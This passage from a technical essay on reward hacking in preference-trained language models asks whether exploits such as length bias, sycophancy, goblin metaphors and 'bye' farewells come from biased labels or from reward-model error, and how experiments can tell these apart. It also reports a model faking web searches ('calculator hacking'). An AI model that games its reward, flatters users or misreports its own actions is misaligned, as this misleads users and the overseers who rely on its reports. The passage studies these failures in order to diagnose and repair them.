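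For example, suppose that a reward model has a single weight, on length, that the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of length, and that the longer one wins 60% of the time. Training then gives a weight of 0.405, and H is 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. In the target set the shorter response always wins, so the gradient of the target loss is 0.6. A training pair won by the longer response has a gradient of −0.4 and therefore an influence of 0.6 · 0.4 / 0.24 = 1. A pair won by the shorter response has an influence of −1.5. Removing ten pairs won by the longer response from a dataset of 1,000 should lower the target loss by 0.01, and refitting the model confirms this.

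In this example, every pair in which the longer response won has the same influence, whether the labeller was biased towards length or the longer response was better. A real reward model also represents quality, so its influence scores can partly separate these cases. But the formula only finds the pairs that support a behaviour, so someone still has to judge whether their labels were fair.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version to favour longer responses, and 4.17% in another to favour more sycophantic ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version and ranked the pairs by influence. The target set for length was 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was concise and helpful, and the one for sycophancy was 171 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and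 objective.

The method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen reversed pair above a randomly chosen untouched one, was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other ranking methods. At the same rate of false alarms, it also found more reversed pairs than GPT-4o did when asked to judge the responses.

An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms when biased labels are rare. If the influence scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags half of the reversed length pairs also flags about 12% of the untouched ones. Only 23% of the flagged pairs would then have reversed labels, so deleting them all would remove mostly good data.

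The choice of target set matters more than its size. Fifty pairs were enough for accurate detection, but target sets that had the opposite bias or were unselected worked less well. Target pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of only 0.620. A developer therefore has to know which behaviour to look for and have some trustworthy comparisons that resemble the training data.

Min and colleagues then applied the length detector to the original labels. People reviewed the 100 pairs with the highest influence and 100 random pairs.

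| Pairs reviewed | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is good evidence that the method finds doubtful labels in real data. It is weaker evidence that a preference for length caused them, because a labeller can wrongly prefer a long answer for other reasons. The 38 pairs whose labels reviewers agreed with matter just as much for attribution, because they also ranked among the strongest supports for long answers.

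Reversing the labels of harmful pairs and retraining improved accuracy on the concise and less sycophantic target sets. But these sets had also determined which labels to reverse. The improvement therefore mainly confirms that the influence estimates correctly predicted whether a reversal would raise or lower accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong, since reversing a correct label could also raise accuracy on such a set.

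Removing pairs can also have little effect. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They removed the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained from the original checkpoint. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. As a control, they also removed random samples of the same size. Any removal experiment should include this control, because a smaller dataset changes a reward model even if the missing pairs had nothing to do with the exploit.

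### Reweighting all the pairs at once

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweighted every pair in the Skywork data to make a reward model rely less on style. They measured this reliance with RM-Bench, a benchmark with right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, the same style as the wrong answer in the Normal part, and the plainer style in the Hard part.

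They first estimated how each training pair affects each part of the benchmark. To do so, they generated many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model that stayed close to it and still fitted the training data fairly well. For each version, they recorded the loss φ on a part of the benchmark, the loss ℓ_z on training pair z, and the average training loss L. The susceptibility of φ to the pair is

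χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

If the versions that fit pair z unusually well also tend to do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving z more weight should lower the loss on Hard. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, but they use random variation between models instead of the inverse of H.

The next step works backwards from a desired change in the benchmark losses, dμ, to a weight for each pair:

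ρ_z = 1 + α · (χ⁺ dμ)_z

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of all susceptibilities and α sets the strength of the change. The main target called for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model with 9 billion parameters on the reweighted data, using five random seeds.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
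|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2), but accuracy on Easy fell by almost as much. It also fell slightly on Normal, where style gives no clue. The new reward model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The benchmark served as both target and test. The model lost 1.4 points on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, which was not fully independent because the researchers had consulted it when choosing the target.

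Besides reweighting pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the roughly 3,900 pairs (about 5.3%) that received a negative weight. The weights depend only on how each pair affects the benchmark, so a swap doesn't mean that the original label was wrong.

Some of the pairs that supported the style preference seem to have had correct labels. Magpie Ultra pairs received less weight on average, although Wang and colleagues found their labels reasonable. In the published examples, the preferred responses are orderly solutions with headings, and they are clearly better than the rejected ones, which are partly broken text. But such pairs improved the reward model's accuracy more on Easy than on Hard, as one would expect if it also learned from them to favor headings. Formatting and quality are confounded in these pairs, and correcting labels would not remove the confounding.

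The weights could not be reduced to a simple rule about length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.228. When the researchers made the weights depend on length alone, Hard accuracy reached 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell sharply to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune the strength of this rule, so a milder version might have done better.

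Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also raised Hard accuracy for other Gemma models, by 16.0 points for a smaller one and 13.6 for a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the style preference came entirely from skewed labels, one would expect the same changes to the data to help both families. The difference suggests that a training pair's effect depends partly on the model, although the training settings also differed.

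### A side effect traced to 2,112 pairs

The clearest causal test in *Patterning in Practice* concerns damage done by the reweighting. One category of RM-Bench contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question instead of refusing. After the reweighting, accuracy on the Easy version of this category dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%.

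Wang and colleagues suspected that training pairs of the same form were the cause, so they searched the data for refusals. They found 2,112 pairs in which a refusal was rejected in favor of an answer more than twice as long. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had a negative weight. Length explained only part of this, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

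The researchers then set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the other weights unchanged, and retrained with five seeds. The drop on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The gain on Hard remained, at 14.6 points. Restoring less than 3% of the dataset therefore removed about 70% of the damage and kept the correction.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between weights and errors, because the researchers changed only the suspected pairs and saw the predicted effect. However, they did not restore 2,112 other pairs with equally low weights as a control, so the result doesn't show whether the refusals mattered specifically or whether restoring any heavily down-weighted pairs would have helped.

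The experiment explains how the reweighting caused the side effect, but not how the original reward model came to prefer elaborate style. A similar test of that preference would remove the pairs that support it most from the unweighted data, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after removing random pairs.

### Retraining a reward model on its known exploits

The experiments so far tested reward models on fixed comparisons. A repair also has to work when a policy optimises against the new reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this with a model that acts as a counsellor. Their reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model rates simulated therapy conversations from 1 to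 6.

Training with the reward model alone raised the MindEval score to a peak of 3.69, but the score then fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. In the researchers' method, Dynalize, a language model reads the policy's responses during training and writes penalties for behaviours that the reward model seems to reward wrongly. With these penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.80. Scores from two other judge models confirmed the difference.

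Dynalize listed 20 behaviours, such as asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words at length before a question. To repair the reward model, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from responses collected during training. The preferred response in each pair showed none of the listed behaviours, and the rejected response to the same prompt showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy against it.

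The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. Exploitation still returned. The MindEval score rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Accuracy on the fixed test set did not reveal this problem, which is consistent with the theorem on audit distributions. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it listed 15 behaviours, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20.

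The two lists overlap more than this suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both, and at least four other entries on the second list closely match entries on the first, including two about restating the patient's words. Some of the others are new, such as a reply of a single word or fragment ("Night.") that closes the conversation without warmth. Many of the original penalties concerned wordy replies, so the corrective pairs may have taught the reward model to favour extreme brevity.

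The lists also don't show how common each behaviour was. The researchers could have tested the repair by counting how often the original 20 behaviours appeared in a policy trained against the new reward model without penalties. They don't report such a count, so some of the old exploits may have become rare while others survived.

They also required each preferred response to score above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. This was meant to ensure quality, but it also selects for any of that model's errors that were not yet on the list. Suppose the old score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Responses in the top quarter are then, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and error. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to favour both.

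Using the old model's score to select the preferred responses can turn that model's errors into dataset bias in the new pairs, as the proxy's labels can in a replay run. So the return of the exploits is only weak evidence that better data can't fix a reward model. In a fairer test, psychologists would choose the preferred responses, or the selection would at least not use the old score.

The experiment also doesn't show what caused the original exploits. The psychologists may have preferred replies that restate the patient's words, or the reward model may have learned to reward restatement because better replies happened to contain it. Counting the listed behaviours in the original 30,000 pairs would have been a useful first step.

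### Penalising length in the reward

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for the unwanted behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The training reward was

reward model score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers ran 600 steps of reinforcement learning with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the policy changed as follows:

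| Measurement | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. In the control runs, where λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty, rather than ordinary training, caused the change.

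Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure that moved from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a penalty on length favours leaving them out even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score. To test this, researchers could use the reward model to score the same short answers with and without a hedge, keeping the number of tokens equal. If the confident versions score higher, confidence is an exploit of the reward model; otherwise it is a by-product of the length penalty.

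Whether a length preference appears to be gone can also depend on the measure. The same researchers re-evaluated a published correction that adjusts scores for length, using five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was now negative for four of the five models, and for three of those it was stronger than before the correction. A policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so the correction had replaced a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

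### What follows when an exploit vanishes or another replaces it

Suppose developers remove the suspected pairs, train a new reward model from the same base model, and train several policies against it. The exploit disappears, but it remains when they instead remove the same number of random pairs. This shows that the suspected pairs were necessary for the exploit under those training conditions, but not that their labels were biased, because removing the pairs would also eliminate an exploit that the reward model learned through confounding.

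Relabelling the pairs can show whether an exploit comes from biased labels or from confounding. If independent labellers reverse many of the labels and the exploit vanishes after training on the new ones, the original labels caused it. If they confirm nearly all of the labels, but removing the pairs still eliminates the exploit, the reward model generalised wrongly from correct choices. Of the 100 high-influence pairs that Min and colleagues reviewed, 47 had wrong labels and 38 had correct ones. Retraining once without all such mislabelled pairs and once without the correctly labelled ones would show how much each group contributes to the preference for length.

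An exploit that survives the removal of pairs is harder to interpret. The remaining pairs may contain the same bias, since removing a few pairs does little to change a skew spread over thousands. The preference may also come from the base model, or from extrapolation to responses unlike any in the training pairs.

When another exploit replaces the first after a repair, the reward model may have favored it all along, so its appearance doesn't show that the reward model is at fault and the labels are fine. Suppose a policy can answer plainly, pad its answer or flatter the user, and starts out doing each equally often, with τ = 0.5. The reward model scores padding 3 points above a plain answer and flattery 2 points above. Ideal training then produces 88% padding and 12% flattery. If a repair removes padding's 3-point advantage and changes nothing else, training produces 96% flattery.

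The reward for flattery is the same before and after the repair, and it may come from biased labels or from reward model error. The rise in flattery doesn't show why padding was rewarded, or that the repair of padding failed. To check whether the repair created the new exploit, developers can use the old reward model to score pairs of responses that differ only in the new behaviour. If the old model already rewarded that behaviour, the repair only exposed it; otherwise, the corrective pairs or the retraining introduced it.

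## Investigations of exploits in deployed models

A company that finds an exploit in a released model rarely repeats the training under controlled conditions, so it has to work backwards from usage logs, training records and reward signals. In April 2026, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of such an investigation into a mostly harmless habit.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at where the words appeared.

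ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, added an instruction to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This is reasonable, but the concentration alone does not show that training caused the mentions. The instruction to be playful might have produced goblins even in a model whose training never rewarded them. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

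The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the comparison was within tasks, the result can't be explained by the words appearing mainly in tasks where every answer scores well.

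This is the mean reward gap from the theory of preference training, measured on the policy's own responses, and it is the strongest evidence in the account. However, OpenAI gives the direction of the gap but not its size, and it doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number consistent with its report is 21 datasets, 16 of them positive, which chance would produce about 1% of the time for any one reward signal. Chance is a less likely explanation if the audit was larger, but a more likely one if OpenAI searched through many signals.

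The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to measure playfulness. Investigators could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in finished responses and scoring them again.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so neither finding explained why goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from Nerdy training to other responses.

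Transfer is plausible because one network produces both kinds of response. But any cause that acts under both conditions, such as another reward or goblins in the fine-tuning data, would also produce parallel increases. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would show whether goblin mentions still rise.

If mentions grow by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, the ratio between the two stays the same. Given the parallel rise, the 78-fold difference probably did not arise during the training that OpenAI tracked. It may come from the prompt itself, earlier training or the users who chose Nerdy. The usage figures led investigators to the right reward, but they don't measure how much that reward contributed.

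*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an outside test that put a few handwritten prompts to five GPT models, ten times each. When asked what they would discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The post takes the results as evidence against an artefact of RLHF, but ten responses are too few to detect a word that appears in one response in 100. The post also quotes a statement from LM Arena, a site where users compare models, that the creature words did appear in its traffic. LM Arena had far more responses to count.

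### Where the reward's preference came from

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward but did not explain why that reward favoured goblins. The answer decides whether the exploit came from biased preference data. There are at least three possibilities:

- People may have compared nerdy responses and preferred those with creatures, so that the bias was in the labels.
- A language model may have judged the responses by written instructions. If these resembled the Nerdy prompt, which says that the world's "strangeness must be acknowledged", a judge could have followed them correctly and still rewarded goblins.
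- The instructions may have been neutral, and the judge may have had its own liking for such metaphors, perhaps because it came from the same family of models.

OpenAI uses both trained reward models and judges to provide rewards. A post on its alignment blog describes a judge as a fixed reasoning model that follows a written rubric. The post also presents ARGO, a method that trains a model to write rubrics whose verdicts agree with those of a reward model. Such a rubric could carry a bias from preference labels into the judge's verdicts, even though the judge was never trained on those labels.

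If the reward came from labels, investigators could count how often labellers chose the version with a goblin in otherwise equal pairs. If it came from a judge, they could keep the responses fixed and change either the rubric or the judge model. The preference depends on the instructions if it disappears under a new rubric, and on the judge if it disappears under a new judge model. Without preference labels there is no label-implied score, so the division into dataset bias and reward model error omits a separate cause, badly written instructions, which has a different remedy.

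Some creature metaphors may not count as errors, because users of the Nerdy personality might want them. The habit is more clearly an exploit when it becomes repetitive or appears in answers to people who never asked for playfulness.

### From one model generation to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can sustain such a habit. A reward for playful style also reinforces a verbal tic that appears in some of the playful responses. The model then produces the tic more often, developers reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on those examples produces the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

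Suppose that an early model discovered the habit because its reward model or judge scored goblins too highly. Through the loop, the next model can learn the habit by imitating the early model's outputs, before it receives any reward. Demonstrations are not preference labels, but OpenAI notes that such outputs can also end up in preference data. If the old reward helped choose the preferred outputs in that data, its error becomes dataset bias for the next reward model.

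Removing the reward might not remove a habit it has already reinforced. Suppose one response in 10,000 mentions a goblin, each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by 5, and each new model starts at the rate where the last one finished. After two generations, the rate is about 25 in 10,000. If developers then remove the reward, the ideal-training formula leaves the odds unchanged, so the third model stays at that rate unless other fine-tuning data dilutes the habit.

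What happened at OpenAI is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy prompt. But its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the flawed reward may still have been in use alongside the contaminated examples. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes at once, the disappearance of goblins from later models would not show whether either change alone would have been enough.

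*Countdown-Code* showed with separate training runs that filtering the fine-tuning data can stop an exploit even while the flawed reward remains. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set that could be used for a similar test with goblins. The set was made by giving Qwen3-4B up to 10,000 ordinary user prompts, along with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to mention a goblin every time, and keeping only the responses that did. Training a model on such data without any goblin reward would isolate the effect of imitation.

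An attribution therefore needs a date and a model generation. "The Nerdy reward caused the goblins" may be right for GPT-5.4 and incomplete for GPT-5.5. It may also be wrong about the origin. Ace Linguist (2026), a blog on language, reports goblins and gremlins in the writer's own chats from around the time GPT-4o came out. Mint's *Explained* says the Nerdy personality was introduced after GPT-5 launched in mid-2025. One person's chat history is weak evidence, but OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If so, the reward would have amplified something the models already did, as the theory requires of any exploit that training reinforces.

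Developers can find out which model a habit began with by giving the same conversations to successive models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had another model write the next response. They traced "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 still did it in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, although the simulation had predicted only 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because system prompts changed. A rise in misbehaviour after a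 launch is therefore not enough to show that the new model's training caused it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI investigated a more serious exploit. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

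OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports more specifically that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The post adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have contributed to the sycophancy.

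The published evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's launch evaluations included no sycophancy test, and the company reports no training run without the new signal. It does report that users in small A/B tests seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed over 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the updated version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's teams later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

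This makes biased feedback plausible but does not distinguish it from reward model error. The A/B tests compared whole models, and the update also changed memory and other features, so users may have liked it for reasons unrelated to flattery. Even if they liked the flattery, the reward model may have exaggerated that preference. Applying Shapira and colleagues' theory of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy requires knowing how often labellers chose agreeing and correcting answers. OpenAI has published neither those rates nor the reward model's scores for such answers.

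OpenAI's explanation also includes the weighting of the rewards, which is a separate cause from biased data or an error in any one reward model. Suppose the primary reward scores flattery 1 point below a plain answer, and the feedback reward scores it 2 points above. If the feedback reward counts 0.3 times as much as the primary one, the total gap is −0.4, and training with τ = 0.5 lowers the share of flattery from 50% to 31%. If it counts 0.6 times as much, the gap is +0.2 and the share rises to 60% instead, even though neither reward's scores have changed.

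The rollback doesn't isolate the effect of the reward signal added in April either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The April signal can't have caused the sycophancy of a model that came before it. To find out how much sycophancy the signal added, OpenAI would have to repeat the April training with and without it and compare the two models.

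### Farewells rewarded with hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

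| Weight of the heart reward | Average predicted chance of a heart | Change in actual hearts | Responses with "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

As the weight on the heart reward grew, the models said goodbye more often. The most strongly optimised one sometimes did so turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Nothing else in the training differed, so the heart reward must have caused the increase. Han and colleagues also looked for a source in the data and found that messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message.

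The live test recorded users' reactions to the optimised models' own responses, which the OpenAI accounts lack. The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, which agrees within the margins of error. On average, the reward model therefore predicted hearts about as well as one could hope, even after training had optimised against it. This suggests that the loss of helpfulness came more from dataset bias, meaning a gap between hearts and quality, than from reward model error. Part of the loss may also reflect the smaller share of training effort that went into helpfulness.

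The average is weak evidence about the farewells, which made up only 2.8% of responses. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, when a goodbye is appropriate. The doubled rate may therefore reflect when the farewells came rather than the word itself, which would make the exploit a case of confounding. Meta could check this in its test records by counting the hearts on farewells that came in the middle of a conversation. If users gave these as many hearts as the reward model predicted, the preference came from users and not from an error in the reward model.

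## Combining the designs in one experiment

OpenAI and Meta did not report how often the same exploits would have appeared with unbiased labels or a different training method. Researchers can find out by varying the labels and the training method separately and measuring how often one specific exploit appears in each trained policy.

### Four arms and one exploit

Suppose that the exploit is a closing paragraph that repeats the answer. Researchers could proceed as follows:

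1. They collect pairs of responses from the starting policy. Because such paragraphs are rare, they add one to some of the responses at random.
2. They delete any closing repetition before scoring a response with a gold model, so the paragraph can't affect the gold score.
3. They draw clean labels at the Bradley-Terry rates for these gold scores. For biased labels, they first add 0.405 to the score of every response with the paragraph, which then wins 60% of comparisons between equally good responses.
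4. They train one policy offline on each set of labels. They also fit a reward model to each set and train a policy online against it. All policies start from the same model.
5. They sample each policy's responses to new prompts at the same KL divergence and count how many contain the paragraph.

Adding the paragraph at random prevents confounding, so researchers who want to include reward model error caused by confounding would have to leave the responses as the policy wrote them. They can also do a replay run for each set of labels to test whether the responses from online training are enough to teach the exploit.

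Researchers should fix the counting rule before training, because if they pick a behaviour for having risen in a few runs, it will usually look more serious than it is. They should also decide in advance what to hold equal between the arms, because this choice can reverse a result. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward that scores the intermediate steps of mathematical solutions. It beat the standard reward by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but lost by 14.3 points after the same number of generated tokens.

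The prevalences in this table are invented for illustration:

| | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 2% | 10% |
| Biased labels | 20% | 70% |

With clean labels, online training raises the paragraph's prevalence from 2% to 10%. This exploit is discovered during training, since the labels never favoured the paragraph. With biased labels, offline training raises the prevalence to 20%, and the increase over the clean arm is inherited from the labels.

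The 70% is harder to interpret because online training can strengthen a preference in the labels even without reward model error. A fifth arm can show how much of the 70% depends on that error. The researchers wrote the labelling rule, so they know the label-implied score of every response, even one unlike any in the data, and can train a policy online directly on that score. If the prevalence in this arm were 50%, biased labels would be enough to produce that level with a perfect reward model, and reward model error would explain the rise from 50% to 70%. The policy in this arm optimises the gold score, so a separate judge would have to measure its quality.

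A real experiment with a similar layout confirms that the effect of skewed data depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions whose majority answer differed between two demographic groups. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained models on each set with five sequences of methods. On questions the data covered, all five sequences made the models more one-sided than the data. The two sequences that ended with GRPO, an online method, did so the least, so online training does not always strengthen a skew as it does in the invented table. But opinions have no true reward, so this experiment cannot separate dataset bias from reward model error.

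### Why a percentage split depends on a convention

In the invented results, biased labels alone add 18 points and online training alone adds 8. Together they add 68 points, from 2% to 70%. The difference is the interaction:

70 − 20 − 10 + 2 = 42 points

These 42 points appear only when the labels are biased and the training is online, so neither cause produces them alone. Anyone who attributes a percentage of the exploit to the labels has to choose how to assign them between the two causes.

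Climate modellers face the same problem when several conditions change between two simulations. Jansma (2026) explains in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* that the effect of one factor depends on which others have already changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about forecasting, where every order of changes splits the total exactly but different orders assign the interaction differently. The Shapley value averages over all orders, which for two factors gives half of the interaction to each.

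| Convention | Biased labels | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Change the labels first | 18 points (26%) | 50 points (74%) |
| Change the training method first | 60 points (88%) | 8 points (12%) |
| Average the two orders (Shapley value) | 39 points (57%) | 29 points (43%) |

All three splits add up to 68 points, and the data can't determine which is right. The Shapley value treats the factors symmetrically, but this is a choice about fairness and isn't evidence of how the exploit arose.

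Developers may care more about how much of the exploit each remedy would remove. Cleaning the labels would remove 60 points of the 68-point increase (88%), and switching to offline training would remove 50 (74%). These percentages add up to 162%, a problem familiar to epidemiologists. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which two exposures separately account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cases but together for only 44.5%, although nobody has both exposures. Such percentages are useful for choosing a remedy but do not show how much of the exploit each cause is responsible for.

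Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes additive from multiplicative models of joint effects. Biased labels multiply the 2% prevalence by 10, and online training multiplies it by 5. Applying both ratios would give a prevalence of 100%, so 70% is less than expected and the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale.

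Combining the two separate effects on the odds scale gives a predicted prevalence of 58%, and the interaction is positive but small. This scale best fits the theory of ideal training, in which a fixed lead in the reward multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor. Most of the 42 points may therefore come from measuring in percentage points, so they are weak evidence that the two causes reinforce each other. Reporting all four prevalences lets readers use the scale or convention that suits their question.

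### How many runs each arm needs

The labels and the training method differ between training runs, so the run is the unit of comparison, not the response. Suppose researchers train two policies with the same recipe but different random seeds, and sample 1,000 responses from each. The exploit's prevalence varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. A test that treats the responses as independent would find a significant difference about three times in four, although only the seed differs. Sampling more responses would make these false findings more frequent.

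*Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with the same reward that had effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioural measure. Each effect was statistically significant relative to controls within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) shows how counting runs can reveal a pattern that is unclear from their individual confidence intervals. It compares sycophancy in 40 GRPO policies, 20 trained to emphasise some value and 20 to suppress one, with a neutral baseline. The confidence intervals reflect variation between responses, and 38 of the 40 overlap the baseline's. But 19 of the 20 policies trained to emphasise a value scored above the baseline average, and all 20 trained to suppress one scored below it.

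If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference that researchers want to detect, the number of runs per arm is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With σ = 10 points and Δ = 15 points, n is about 7 runs per arm, or 28 for the four arms. A t-test needs about eight per arm because σ is also estimated from the data.

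An interaction combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. Detecting an interaction of 15 points therefore takes about 14 runs per arm. For an interaction of 42 points, the formula gives two runs per arm, but that is too few to show how much the results vary.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, introduced this kind of calculation to deep reinforcement learning researchers and warned that it can be inaccurate when the assumptions of the test fail. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, applies the same formula to language models trained with automatically checked rewards. With a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99. Verma stresses that this standard deviation must be estimated from complete runs with different seeds, not from checkpoints of one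 run or from the sampling error of a test set.

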